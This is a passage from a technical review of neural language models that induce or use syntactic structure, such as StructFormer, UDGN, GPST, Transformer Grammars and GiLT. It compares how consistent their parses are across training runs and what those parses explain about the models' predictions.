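Spreading out the starting values gives 0.9 of the 1.1 points that ON-LSTM gains, and adding the refine gate brings the gain to slightly more than 1.1. Gu and colleagues conclude that language needs memories of many lengths but not a strictly enforced hierarchy among them. They still recommend cumax when the order matters for its own sake, but note that it is slower and less stable in large networks.

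But perplexity doesn't measure how good a network's trees are. Htut, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Inducing Constituency Trees through Neural Machine Translation*, evaluated both trees and performance when PRPN and ON-LSTM generated the English side of translations. They expected translation to teach a network more about grammar than language modelling does, because translation depends more on meaning. They trained each model five times. The table shows medians for German to English, with standard deviations in brackets.

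| Network | Translation score (BLEU) | F1 of trees |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 26.1 (0.3) | – |
| PRPN | 29.6 (0.5) | 53.0 (15.2) |
| ON-LSTM | 28.3 (0.9) | |
| – layer 1 | | 42.4 (13.5) |
| – layer 2 | | 28.5 (16.5) |
| – layer 3 | | 19.7 (12.5) |

Both networks translated better than the LSTM here, although the advantage mostly disappeared when they used pieces of words instead of whole words. The best trees were also better than those from language models trained on the same English text, which had a median F1 of 44.6 for PRPN and 38.1 for ON-LSTM's second layer.

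But the trees varied enormously between runs that translated about equally well. The layer with the best trees also changed from run to run, whereas it was always layer 2 in the language models trained on this text. Htut and colleagues conclude that translation models can do well without exploiting the latent tree. Their results show only that good translation doesn't depend on a tree that resembles syntax. A network could still depend on a pattern of forgetting that doesn't resemble syntax, and they did not test this by altering the gates.

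Htut and colleagues also failed to reproduce ON-LSTM's original perplexity. Their language model had a perplexity of 81.1 on the Penn Treebank instead of 56.2, possibly because of different settings. Its three layers had median F1 scores of 21.9, 20.5 and 25.1, compared with 21.3 for random trees. The model used the same equations as the original and its cells were just as strictly ordered, but its trees had almost nothing to do with grammar, so the ordering alone does not produce syntactic trees.

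### What a person can read from the gates

Part of the claim to interpretability holds by design, because no cell can keep a larger share of its old content than its master forget gate allows. If the master forget gate is near 0 for the first 80 positions at some word, the network has cleared those cells, and a person can see this without training a probe. Because the neurons are ordered, a single point can also summarise a whole layer's forgetting, which isn't possible for an ordinary LSTM.

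The equations alone don't establish that a phrase ends at that point. Where both master gates are open, the ordinary gates control each cell separately, so a low-numbered cell can keep its content while a higher-numbered one loses it. The network can also write back what it has just erased from a cell, because the new content $\hat{c}_t$ depends on the previous hidden state. Information survives a FLUSH in the hierarchical multiscale LSTM in much the same way.

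An F1 of 47.7 doesn't show whether the network treats these points as the ends of phrases, since an ordinary LSTM scores almost the same and the parser is biased towards English. Changing the master gates of a trained network might help answer this. One could keep the high-numbered cells from being cleared at the end of a relative clause, or clear them in the middle of one, and see whether the network predicts the wrong form of the main verb. If errors appeared mainly when the change removed the subject from memory, the order of the cells would help explain how the network handles grammar.

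## StructFormer, UDGN and GPST: language models that induce a parse

Researchers have to build ON-LSTM's tree afterwards from its gate values, because the model has no parser. StructFormer, UDGN and GPST each contain a component that proposes a parse, which later layers use to process the sentence. This makes the claim to interpretability more direct, because the structure a person reads is also an input to the rest of the network. None of the three is trained on annotated trees, so the parser learns only from the network's errors in predicting words. In a research poster, Arps describes one version of StructFormer as having performance similar to an ordinary Transformer's "but higher interpretability".

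### StructFormer: distances and heights

StructFormer (Shen, Tay and colleagues, 2020) is a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words. Its parser is a small convolutional network that takes each word and its neighbours on both sides as input. It outputs a syntactic distance for each gap between words, as PRPN does, and a height for each word. A word with a large height should be close to the root of the dependency tree.

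Finding the head of a word takes two steps:

1. Start at the word and extend the stretch in both directions, stopping at any gap whose distance is larger than the word's height.
2. Choose the word with the largest height in that stretch as the head.

Suppose the words in *Write an essay* have heights of 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with distances of 2 between *Write* and *an* and 1 between *an* and *essay*. The stretch around *an* stops at the gap on the left, because 2 is greater than 1.5, but continues across the gap on the right. The stretch is therefore *an essay*, and the head of *an* is *essay*. Neither gap is large enough to stop the stretch around *essay*, so it covers the whole sentence, and the head of *essay* is *Write*. *Write* is the root because it has the largest height.

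To train this by gradient descent, StructFormer replaces both steps with probabilities. If $\delta_i$ is the height of word $i$ and $\tau_k$ is the distance between words $k$ and $k+1$, the probability that the stretch reaches back as far as word $l$ is

$$\sigma\big((\delta_i - \max(\tau_l, \dots, \tau_{i-1}))/\mu_1\big),$$

and a matching formula covers the right-hand side. Together they give every stretch $[l,r]$ a probability. A softmax over the heights divided by $\mu_2$ then gives each word in the stretch a probability of being the head, and the network adds up the results:

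$$p(j \mid i) = \sum_{[l,r]} p(j \mid [l,r])\; p([l,r] \mid i).$$

With $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 0.5$, the stretch for *an* is *an essay* with probability 0.53, the whole phrase with probability 0.20, *an* alone with 0.20 and *Write an* with 0.07. *Essay* wins the softmax in *an essay* with probability 0.88 and in the whole phrase with probability 0.12. Its total is 0.53 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.49. The same calculation for every pair gives this matrix:

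| Word | Head is *Write* | Head is *an* | Head is *essay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0 (before deletion 0.87) | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| an | 0.24 | 0 (before deletion 0.26) | 0.49 |
| essay | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0 (before deletion 0.33) |

StructFormer sets the diagonal to zero, because a word can't be its own head, and does not rescale the rest. The usual readout takes the largest number in each row. This correctly makes *essay* the head of *an* and *Write* the head of *essay*. But it also makes *essay* the head of *Write*, because the readout assigns every word a head, even the root. The links therefore contain a loop, and in a longer sentence they can form several separate groups, each with its own loop.

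A Transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel. In StructFormer, each of them has two learned weights, $p_{\text{parent}}$ and $p_{\text{dep}}$, which sum to 1 and determine how much information flows from heads to dependents and how much flows the other way:

$$p_{i,j} = p_{\text{parent}}\, p(j \mid i) + p_{\text{dep}}\, p(i \mid j).$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the attention from *an* is limited to 0.40 for *essay* and 0.20 for *Write*. The network multiplies these limits by ordinary attention scores between 0 and 1. The parse therefore weakens some connections without removing them. Information about *Write* can also reach *an* through *essay*, one layer later.

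On the Penn Treebank, StructFormer had a perplexity of 60.9 on hidden words, compared with 64.1 for a plain Transformer. Its constituency trees, which come from the distances alone, had an F1 of 54.0 on the *Wall Street Journal* test set, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees. Its dependency links had a UAS of 46.2 when scored against one standard conversion of the treebank and 36.2 against another.

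Shen and colleagues also trained versions in which information could flow in only one direction along each link. When it flowed only from heads to dependents, the F1 fell to 40.2. When it flowed only from dependents to heads, the UAS averaged 15.2, with a standard deviation of 18.2 between runs. Perplexity rose only to about 63 in both versions, which is still better than the plain Transformer. The network thus predicted words almost as well with a far worse parse, but the change also removed half of the routes for information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the parse.

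### UDGN: links without a direction

UDGN (Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network) also fills in hidden words, but its parser is a bidirectional LSTM. As Shen describes it, the LSTM gives each word one vector for its role as a dependent and another for its role as a head. The dot product of word $i$'s dependent vector and word $j$'s head vector, after a softmax over all $j$, gives the probability $p_{ij}$ that $j$ is the head of $i$. UDGN then discards the direction:

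$$m_{ij} = p_{ij} + p_{ji} - p_{ij}\,p_{ji}.$$

This is the probability that at least one of the two words is the head of the other, if the two events are independent. If *essay* is the head of *an* with probability 0.6 and *an* is the head of *essay* with probability 0.1, the link has a strength of 0.64.

The link strength scales all the information that passes between the two words. Several channels carry this information, and a softmax divides the link among them. The channels are meant to specialise in different relations, such as subject or object, and Shen found that some do correlate with particular dependency labels. When Shen replaced them with one large channel, the parser gave every word the same probability of being the head, and perplexity on the Penn Treebank rose from 60 to 663.

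UDGN's UAS was 52.5 on the *Wall Street Journal* test set when each word took its most probable head, and 50.2 when an algorithm forced the links to form a tree. But Shen points out that the direction of a link may be arbitrary, because $m_{ij}$ stays the same when $p_{ij}$ and $p_{ji}$ are swapped. The direction of a link in UDGN's parse is therefore much less informative than the link itself. After training on 42 million tokens, UDGN had a UAS of 45.6, but 61.7% of the reference links were present if direction was ignored.

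Whether UDGN predicted better than a Transformer also depended on the amount of text. On the Penn Treebank, which has about a million words, UDGN did better, with a perplexity of 60.4 to the Transformer's 68.9. On the 42 million tokens, the Transformer did better, with 17.0 to UDGN's 19.7.

### From R2D2 to GPST

GPST (Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer) induces constituency trees. It grew out of R2D2, whose full title includes the phrase "interpretable hierarchical language modeling". *R2D2* (Hu, Mi and colleagues, 2021) computes a vector for every stretch of words from the bottom up, as Maillard and colleagues did, but with a small Transformer as the composition function. The network uses the same straight-through method as the Gumbel Tree-LSTM to select one way to split each stretch, rather than averaging over all of them. It learns by predicting each word from two vectors, one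 for everything to its left and one for everything to its right.

The number of compositions grows with the cube of the sentence length, which is too slow when each one requires a Transformer. R2D2 therefore prunes the options. Once it has built short phrases, it merges the neighbouring pair to which it assigns the highest confidence into a single unit and discards every longer span that would split the pair. Pruning cut the time for one pass through a small training corpus from an estimated 50 million hours to seven, but an early wrong merge permanently rules out many trees.

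Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers*, turned this into a model that can also generate text. GPST has two parts that share a composition function. The first, the composition model, resembles DIORA. For a stretch from word $i$ to word $j$, it composes a vector $\mathbf{i}^k_{i,j}$ and a score $a^k_{i,j}$ for each split $k$, and averages the vectors:

$$\mathbf{i}_{i,j} = \sum_{k} w^k_{i,j}\,\mathbf{i}^k_{i,j}, \qquad w^k_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(a^k_{i,j})}{\sum_{k'} \exp(a^{k'}_{i,j})}.$$

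*Write an essay* can be split in two ways. If *(Write an) essay* scores 0.2 and *Write (an essay)* scores 2.2, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The tree records only the higher-scoring split, although 12% of the phrase's vector comes from the other. A second, top-down pass computes a vector for each word's context, and the composition model learns by predicting the word from that vector.

The second part of GPST generates the sentence and its tree from left to right with a stack, using the two shift-reduce actions of SPINN. A few Transformer layers predict whether to compose the top two items or generate a word, and further layers predict the word. In training, GPST uses the composition model's averaged vectors in place of the vectors the stack would hold. These are all available at once, so the Transformer can process the whole series of actions in parallel. GPST therefore trains far faster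 than the unsupervised RNNG, though it still takes 1.5 to 5 times as long as an ordinary GPT.

Training on next-word prediction distorted the trees. A left-branching tree combines words as early as possible, so a summary of the preceding words is always available, and training favoured such trees. Hu and colleagues therefore block the next-word error from adjusting the split scores, which are then trained only through the composition model's predictions. Their ablations measure how this affects the trees and performance. The second column gives the average score on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The F1 scores are for trees that the composition model builds from the whole sentence.

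| Network trained on 116 million tokens | GLUE average | F1 with the treebank |
|---|---|---|
| GPST | 72.2 | 57.5 |
| GPST, next-word error also adjusts the splits | 71.6 | 42.5 |
| GPST, no phrase vectors passed to the generator | 71.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2, same training text | 71.4 | – |

Hu and colleagues conclude that poor structures harm performance. Their result is in that direction, but when F1 fell by 15 points, performance on the tasks fell by only 0.6 points. Larger versions of GPST had a clearer lead over GPT-2, scoring 79.0 against 77.5 at the medium size.

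Unlike GPT-2, GPST has phrase vectors that a person can inspect, and Hu and colleagues see "great potential to enhance interpretability" in them. However, as in the full RNNG, the model can still use a phrase's individual words after the phrase is finished. The Transformer can attend to its hidden states from all earlier actions, including those for single words, so information can reach a prediction without passing through the phrase vector.

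### Three runs of each model on the same English text

The original evaluations of these models used different texts, model sizes and scores. Arps and colleagues trained all three on the same English text, about 100 million tokens from a collection made for training language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. They trained each model three times from different random starts, with about 15 million parameters each time. For StructFormer, they used the variant from Momen, Arps and Kallmeyer (2023), *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models*. This variant places the parser in the middle of the Transformer, so several ordinary attention layers mix information between words before the parse has any effect.

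All three models induced noticeably different structures from one run to the next. For StructFormer and UDGN, Arps and colleagues describe the UAS between runs as falling in "a very similar range of around 15 points", and they report a similar trend in the F1 between GPST's runs. The comparison with trivial structures makes the differences easier to picture. For the dependency models, the two simplest rules make the previous word or the next word the head:

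| Run | Head is the previous word | Head is the next word | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructFormer 1 | 48.2% | 31.8% | 80.0% |
| StructFormer 2 | 39.2% | 46.9% | 86.1% |
| StructFormer 3 | 31.6% | 51.4% | 83.0% |
| UDGN 1 | 18.2% | 49.6% | 67.8% |
| UDGN 2 | 13.9% | 47.3% | 61.2% |
| UDGN 3 | 13.0% | 48.9% | 61.9% |

Arps and colleagues conclude that the structures are not similar to trivial ones. That is true of each rule taken alone, but the last column, which adds the two figures, shows that StructFormer attaches at least four words in five to a neighbour. Which neighbour it chooses more often varies between runs. Many real dependencies also join neighbours, as in *an essay*, so these attachments are not necessarily wrong. But few links remain to show how StructFormer analyses a sentence beyond pairs of adjacent words.

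GPST's runs differ in which way their trees lean. The first run's trees had an F1 of 16.4 against left-branching trees and 21.0 against right-branching ones, while the third run's had 39.8 and 11.5. Both runs produce binary trees, which have the same number of phrases for a given sentence, so at least 23% of the phrases in the third run's trees must be missing from the first run's. The third run's scores also suggest that blocking the next-word error does not always prevent trees from leaning left.

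Each run largely settles on its own analysis, so the variation between runs is not just noise from stopping at an arbitrary step. Within a run, the structures changed most in the first 20,000 training steps. After 50,000 steps, structures from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart matched each other with a UAS of at least 89 for StructFormer and 95 for UDGN, and an F1 of at least 87 for GPST. These small changes continue and can add up.

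The dependency models agreed little with conventional parsers, with a UAS between about 14 and 26. Fewer than 7% of their dependency graphs were connected trees, probably in part because the models tend to attach words to their neighbours. Two adjacent words attached to each other are disconnected from the rest of the sentence unless another word attaches to one of them. The UAS is also low partly because UDGN's links have no reliable direction, and UAS counts a correct link as an error when its arrow points the wrong way. This affects comparisons both with the parser and between runs. Arps and colleagues also note that both models put much of their probability on links between pieces of the same word. They excluded these links, but what remained was often weak.

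GPST's trees had an F1 of around 40. For the third run it was 41.1, with a precision of 33.1 and a recall of 55.4. Precision is low partly because GPST's trees are binary. Against binary versions of the parser's trees, the F1 was 38.0 or 42.6, depending on the method of conversion. The F1 of 57.5 in the original paper is not comparable, because Hu and colleagues first trained GPST further on the treebank's sentences, without the trees, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation set. Right-branching trees reach a similar F1 on the *Wall Street Journal* test set, but GPST's trees have little in common with them, so GPST's trees must match the parser's on other phrases.

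On BLiMP, none of the three beat a plain Transformer of similar size trained on the same text:

| Model | BLiMP average | Subject–verb agreement | Ellipsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 76.3 | 85.6 | 80.7 |
| StructFormer | 73.5 | 84.2 | 75.8 |
| GPST | 72.4 | 87.6 | 59.2 |
| UDGN | 69.8 | 73.8 | 75.8 |

GPST did best on agreement. Its lead was largest when a relative clause containing another noun separated the subject from the verb. On those sentences it scored 73.7, compared with 67.0 for the Transformer. RNNGs also have their advantage in this kind of sentence. But GPST was behind on seven of the twelve phenomena. The comparison also mixes two kinds of model, because GPST predicts words from left to right while the other three fill in hidden words.

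### Brackets, where the true structure is known

English sentences have no undisputed correct parse to compare these structures with, so Arps and colleagues also trained the models on strings of brackets. In a Dyck language, every opening bracket must have a closing bracket of the same type, and the pairs must nest. With two types, `( [ ] ( ) )` is well formed and `( [ ) ]` is not. Each string has one correct structure, which links each opening bracket to its partner. Arps (2026) notes that a network that captures this structure learns such languages much more easily.

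The training strings had up to 96 brackets, nested up to seven deep, with 1, 2 or 64 types. A fourth language, Dyck-u, adds an unspecified bracket that can pair with any type. This bracket imitates agreement in English, where *fish* can be singular or plural, so it goes with both *swims* and *swim*. The table gives the range of results over three runs, on strings no longer than those in training.

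| Language | StructFormer, UAS | UDGN, UAS | GPST, F1 | GPST, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 type | 3–6 | 8 | 32–35 | 46–50 |
| 2 types | 7–17 | 62–67 | 46–56 | 66–80 |
| 64 types | 8 | 72–84 | 62 | 88–89 |
| Dyck-u | 4–8 | 48–78 | 42–48 | 59–68 |

With 64 bracket types, UDGN and GPST recovered most of the true structure. GPST's binary trees again lower its F1 but not its recall. With only one type, UDGN linked every bracket to the marker at the start or end of the string. Arps and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary was too small. Another likely reason is that a network can check such strings by counting open brackets, without matching each closing bracket to its opening one.

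StructFormer failed on all four languages, and the worked matrix above helps to show why. Its parser often gave a bracket a large probability of being its own head. The network then deleted that probability without rescaling the others, which were left small and nearly equal. In one run on Dyck-u, 90% of the link probabilities were below 0.17, whereas in a UDGN run, more than half of the brackets had a link with a probability above 0.6. With 64 types, StructFormer's runs agreed fairly well, but only because they chose the start marker as the head of 78–91% of the brackets, a kind of consistency that balanced trees also have.

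StructFormer learned the languages despite this poor parse. Arps and colleagues made minimal pairs by swapping or replacing brackets, and on strings of familiar length, every model chose the well-formed string close to 100% of the time. StructFormer must have tracked the brackets in some way that its parse does not show, possibly in the ordinary attention layers before the parser. Of the three models, it is the clearest case of a network that performs well while the structure read from it contains almost no information.

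The models differed more on strings of up to 192 brackets. On Dyck-u, GPST had the highest accuracy with every kind of error, and its accuracy fell least when the two altered brackets were far apart. UDGN beat the plain Transformer by 8.8 points when two brackets were swapped, and StructFormer was slightly better than the Transformer. GPST's stack suits this task, as an RNNG's suits nested clauses. But GPST's trees on Dyck-u contain only about 60–70% of the true phrases. Arps and colleagues also did not test GPST with trivial trees in place of its own, so its advantage may come from other parts of the design.

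GPST was also the only model whose structures Arps and colleagues found consistent across runs on both short and long strings. They describe UDGN's consistency on long strings as generally very low, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy there. With 64 types, two of its runs found 83.1% and 79.0% of the true links on long strings, so those runs must have shared at least 62% of their links.

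### Explaining one trained model

The problem that repeated runs revealed in the Gumbel Tree-LSTM also affects these newer models. If one run of GPST groups *Write* with *an*, another groups *an* with *essay*, and both predict equally well, then neither the training text nor the task requires either grouping.

Each tree could still explain the run that produced it, since that run's predictions might get much worse if it were given the other run's trees. But people usually believe such an explanation because the tree looks sensible or the model performs well, and instability weakens both reasons. A model can perform well with many different trees, and with enough runs, some will produce sensible trees by chance. The remaining way to support the explanation is to intervene on the trained network itself, for instance by swapping the parses of two trained UDGNs and measuring how much their predictions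 change. The ablations of StructFormer and GPST don't do this, because each requires training a new network.

The instability may come from language itself, since some sentences have more than one good parse. *Inducing Syntactic Structure*, the Heinrich Heine Universität Düsseldorf research project behind the comparison, starts from the observation that linguists have proposed a large variety of structures across theories and treebanks. StructFormer's UAS changes by ten points depending on which of two conventions is used as the reference, even though its links stay the same. Arps and colleagues leave open whether the inconsistency comes from weak models or from the ambiguity of the problem.

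Hu and colleagues made a similar argument for R2D2, whose F1 was 48.1, lower than DIORA's 51.4. They counted how many of its phrases were compatible with a dependency tree, meaning that only one word in the phrase has links to words outside it. *An essay* passes this test in *Write an essay quickly*, but *essay quickly* does not. On this measure R2D2 scored 69.3% and DIORA 67.8%. They suggest that R2D2 may prefer structures that differ from the textbook's but are "self-consistent". The suggestion is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing R2D2's trees across repeated runs, which these scores don't do.

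The newest evidence on this point comes from *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*. Its training sentences come from a small artificial grammar that gives many of them several valid parses, and a tree counts as correct if it matches any of these. Some disagreement between good runs was harmless, because they produced different valid parses. But the share of trees that were valid parses ranged from 1% to 100% across runs that differed only in their random seed. Ambiguity cannot explain that range, since every valid parse counted as correct.

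The bracket languages also weaken the reply. All of them except Dyck-u are unambiguous, yet StructFormer never found their structure and UDGN's accuracy with 64 types varied by 12 points between runs. In English, ambiguity also can't explain disconnected graphs, because no standard theory of grammar leaves a sentence in unrelated pieces. The reply works best for GPST, whose trees are at least complete. When a phrase has three equal parts, a binary tree has to group two of them first, and nothing in the language determines which two. Comparing GPST's runs only on phrases that a non-binary reference also contains would show how much of their disagreement comes from this. Even if most of it did, it would still be unclear whether the network relies on the grouping it produced.

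*Hierarchical Token Merging* also tries a remedy. It trains many models, keeps the one-third whose parses agree most often with the others', and combines their parses by voting on individual phrases. A new model trained on the resulting trees produced valid parses for 93% of new sentences on average, compared with 42% for the best trivial rule. The sentences had at most eight words and came from an artificial grammar, so the method may not carry over to English. The combined tree can also differ from the trees that the individual models produced, so it may describe the language well without describing how any of those models works. The new model doesn't induce its trees from text alone, because it was trained on the earlier models' parses.

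## Transformer Grammars and GiLT: supplied parses in Transformers

StructFormer, UDGN and GPST learn a different structure in each training run. A supplied parse avoids this problem because the parser gives a sentence the same tree in every run. The tree may still have little effect on the network's predictions. In a Transformer language model, every word can attend to every earlier word, so a designer who adds a parse must also decide how strictly it limits attention.

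### Predicting a word from its ancestors

The dependency RNN, a recurrent network from before the Transformer era, sets a very strict limit. Mirowski and Vlachos (2015), in *Dependency Recurrent Neural Language Models for Sentence Completion*, designed it to predict each word only from its ancestors in a dependency tree: its head, the head of its head, and so on up to the root. If $T$ is the tree without its words and $A(w_i)$ is the series of ancestors of word $w_i$, the probability of the sentence $S$ is

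$$P(S \mid T) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid A(w_i)).$$

In their example, the ancestors of *very* are *saw*, *binoculars* and *strong*. The network starts at the root and reads down one path at a time, resetting its hidden state before each path. Words near the root lie on several paths, but each word counts only once towards the sentence's probability.

Once the tree is fixed, no word outside the path can affect a prediction, so a person knows exactly which words to look at. But this restriction also excludes a lot of useful information. In *Write an essay quickly*, *essay* and *quickly* each have *Write* as their only ancestor, so the network predicts the same probabilities in both places. Mirowski and Vlachos also trained a version that receives grammatical labels such as subject, which could help distinguish such places, but it was mostly less accurate.

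Each test sentence had a missing word and five grammatical candidates to fill it. The best network that read the words in order chose correctly 42.3% of the time, and the best dependency RNN did so 52.7% of the time. But the dependency RNN needs a complete tree before it can score any word, so it can rank finished sentences but can't write one unless someone supplies the tree in advance.

### One summary for each phrase

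An RNNG avoids this limitation by generating the tree along with the words. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, brought the same idea to Transformers. They write a sentence and its constituency tree as one series of symbols, with a labelled bracket at each end of every phrase:

```
(VP Write (NP an essay NP) VP)
```

The Transformer learns to predict this series one symbol at a time. Brackets in the text don't force a network to compose phrases, and in the 2018 experiments on agreement, an LSTM that read brackets and words did about as well as one that read only words. A Transformer Grammar therefore also changes the attention mask, so that the network can use a finished phrase only through a summary of it.

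A closing bracket now has to summarise its phrase, attending only to the parts of that phrase, and also predict the next symbol, attending to everything still on the stack. Each position can use only one mask, so Sartran and colleagues write every closing bracket twice. The drawing shows the mask for the three-word sentence *Write an essay*. Each row is a position in the series, and the marks show which positions it can attend to (`s` when it summarises a phrase, `x` otherwise).

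```
                       1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
1  (VP                 x
2  Write               x  x
3  (NP                 x  x  x
4  an                  x  x  x  x
5  essay               x  x  x  x  x
6  NP)  summarise      .  .  s  s  s  s
7  NP)  predict        x  x  .  .  .  x  .
8  VP)  summarise      s  s  .  .  .  s  .  s
9  VP)  predict        .  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  .
```

Row 6 can attend to the opening bracket of the noun phrase, its two words and itself. No later row can attend to columns 3 to 5, so anything about *an* or *essay* that affects a later symbol has to pass through column 6. Row 8 then combines *Write* with the summary in column 6, much as an RNNG does when it closes a phrase. (The drawing omits the start-of-text marker, which every row except the two summarising ones can attend to.) The masks for a training sentence follow from its brackets, so the Transformer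 can process all the positions in parallel and trains much faster than an RNNG.

Unlike a phrase vector in a Tree-LSTM, the summary consists of one vector per layer, and information about a word nested several phrases deep needs at least that many layers to reach the outermost summary. The summary can also include information from outside the phrase. Row 4 attends to *Write*, so from the second layer on, the summary of *an essay* can contain information about *Write*. Sartran and colleagues expect little of this, because later symbols can get the same information more directly. This is a reasonable argument about what training favours, but it would take measurements to confirm it.

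### Better grammar, worse memory

Sartran and colleagues trained 100 networks of each kind on about 40 million words of newspaper text. The networks had 252 million parameters. The table gives averages.

| Network | SG | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Grammar | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |
| Bracketed text, ordinary attention | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
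| Words only | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |

Most of the gain in syntactic generalization (SG) comes from the brackets, which add 10.7 points even with ordinary attention. The mask adds another 2.3. The two tree networks were about equally good at picking the right parse from 300 candidates, with an F1 of 93.7 for the Transformer Grammar and 93.6 for the network with ordinary attention.

The mask hurts predictions most on whole documents, where the network can see only a summary of each earlier sentence. To find out what is lost, Sartran and colleagues compared the log probabilities that the two tree networks gave to the actual next word. The Transformer Grammar's were lower by 0.05 on frequent words and by 0.55 on rare ones. They were also lower by 0.29 on words that had occurred in an earlier sentence but not yet in the current one, compared with 0.13 on words that had not occurred at all. A name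 from three sentences ago, for example, is hard to repeat from a summary. Word frequency and earlier occurrence explain only about 4% and 1% of the variation between the two networks, but the differences are in the direction one would expect from the mask.

A probe can easily predict the immediate parts of a phrase from the closing bracket that summarises it. It has more trouble predicting which words the phrase contains, and does better at this with the closing brackets of the network that has ordinary attention. So the summaries seem to preserve a phrase's structure better than its wording. In a Transformer Grammar, later predictions can get information about the phrase only from its summary, so the summary is at least the right place to probe.

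### Training on the wrong trees

Trivial trees are very harmful here, although they did not harm most Tree-LSTM encoders. Sartran and colleagues retrained both tree networks on left-branching trees, right-branching trees, and "reversed" trees, which mirror the order of the parts in every phrase while leaving the words in place. This table gives perplexity on single sentences from the validation set.

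| Trees | Transformer Grammar, perplexity | Transformer Grammar, SG | Ordinary attention, perplexity | Ordinary attention, SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 31.5 | 82.5 | 30.9 | 80.2 |
| Right-branching | 34.2 | 52.1 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Left-branching | 45.4 | 57.2 | 34.3 | 64.3 |
| Reversed | 49.3 | 53.9 | 38.5 | 57.3 |
| Words only | – | – | 32.2 | 69.5 |

All the altered trees gave worse results than having no tree. Left-branching trees raised the perplexity of the Transformer Grammar by 44%, but that of the network with ordinary attention by only 11%. The network with ordinary attention can learn to ignore unhelpful brackets, while the Transformer Grammar has to compose whatever they enclose. Right-branching trees hurt both about equally, probably because their phrases all close at the end of the sentence, so the mask hides almost nothing until then. The mask thus makes a network depend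 more on its tree, which is what anyone trying to explain the network by its tree would want. But these networks were newly trained on the altered trees, and nobody swapped the trees of a network that had already learned from parses.

### Dependency trees and softer limits

*Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) adapted the two masks to dependency trees. The network generates words and the links between them. After *Write an essay*, it generates one link that makes *essay* the head of *an*, and another that makes *Write* the head of *essay*. For each link, one position attends only to the two words being joined. Later positions attend to the resulting vector in place of the head, and can no longer attend to the dependent.

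On SG, the network scored 83.9, against 81.1 for a Transformer that generated the same words and links with ordinary attention and 76.6 for one that generated only words. The network that generated links with ordinary attention did better on BLiMP (77.3 against 76.1) and had a lower perplexity (14.4 against 14.9). Zhao and colleagues suggest that BLiMP also tests meaning, which the mask makes harder to learn. When these two networks chose among trees that a parser had proposed, both reached a UAS of 97.0. The parser alone reached 96.9, so this test left little room for a difference. Even so, a person could not tell from the parses alone which network had to route its information along them.

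The network in *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) records how deeply each word is nested in the phrases built so far, instead of putting brackets in the text. After *The dog is*, the record is 1, 1, 0, because *The dog* is a complete phrase and *is* doesn't belong to one yet. When the network predicts *happy*, it also attaches that word to *The dog*. This completes the tree ((The dog) (is happy)) and changes the record to 2, 2, 2, 2. Each depth has a learned vector, which the network adds to the word's key before computing attention. The network can therefore learn to skip words inside finished phrases, but it doesn't have to.

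Murty and colleagues report an SG score of 82.3, compared with 69.5 for an ordinary Transformer. In sentences such as *The author that hurt the senators is*, their network gave less attention to *senators* when predicting the verb, and it predicted the right verb more often. This suggests that the lower attention helped, but they didn't raise the attention to *senators* again to see whether the errors came back. In a later reimplementation in *GiLT*, the advantage on SG was much smaller, 74.6 against 72.1.

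### GiLT: a dependency graph that adjusts attention

GiLT (Graph-Infused Layers Transformer) combines the soft approach of Pushdown Layers with dependency graphs. A graph is looser than a tree, since a word in it can have several heads or none. GiLT learns from graphs that a parser has produced, but after training it builds its own, one word at a time:

1. When the network has predicted a word, it scores every possible link between that word and the earlier ones, in both directions.
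2. It predicts how many links the word should have, and adds that many of the highest-scoring ones.
3. It computes three features for every word so far: its degree (how many links it has), its distance from the newest word, and its depth below the root.
4. It turns the features of each word into a vector and adds this to the word's key.

If $h_j$ is the vector of an earlier word, $e_{kj}$ its feature vector at step $k$ and $h_k$ the vector of the current word, the basic attention score is

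$$(h_j + e_{kj})^{\top} W_{\text{key}}^{\top} W_{\text{query}}\, h_k.$$

The features also record the direction of links. A link from a head to its dependent adds 10 to the head's degree and 1 to the dependent's. Distances are weighted in the same way, so if *Write* is the head of *essay*, the distance from *Write* to *essay* is 10 and the distance back is 1. A word that isn't yet connected to the root has a depth of 0.

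The table compares GiLT with ordinary Transformers. Three versions of GiLT learned from semantic graphs, which link words by their roles in the sentence's meaning, and one learned from ordinary dependency trees. The BLiMP scores cover only every tenth sentence pair.

| Network | Perplexity | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 14.8 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Words only, larger network | 14.7 | 75.4 | 71.8 |
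| GiLT, dependency trees | 15.5 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| GiLT, predicate–argument graphs | 15.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| GiLT, DELPH-IN graphs | 14.9 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| GiLT, Prague graphs | 14.9 | 75.7 | 79.7 |

The Prague graphs raised SG by 7.6 points, and the larger network shows that extra parameters don't explain the gain. The dependency trees raised SG by only 0.2, so the gain depends heavily on the kind of graph. The Prague graphs have the fewest links per sentence, which may make them less noisy and easier to predict.

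*GiLT* reports no test with random, shuffled or otherwise altered graphs. The closest tests are ablations that train new networks without one of the features. SG fell to 75.3 without degree, 75.1 without distance and 73.8 without depth, while perplexity stayed at 14.9. BLiMP rose slightly without degree or depth. These results suggest that the features help with the constructions in the SG suites but do little for prediction in general. However, every version still had to learn to predict the links. Without a version that predicts links but leaves attention alone, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from using the graph and how much from learning to predict the links.

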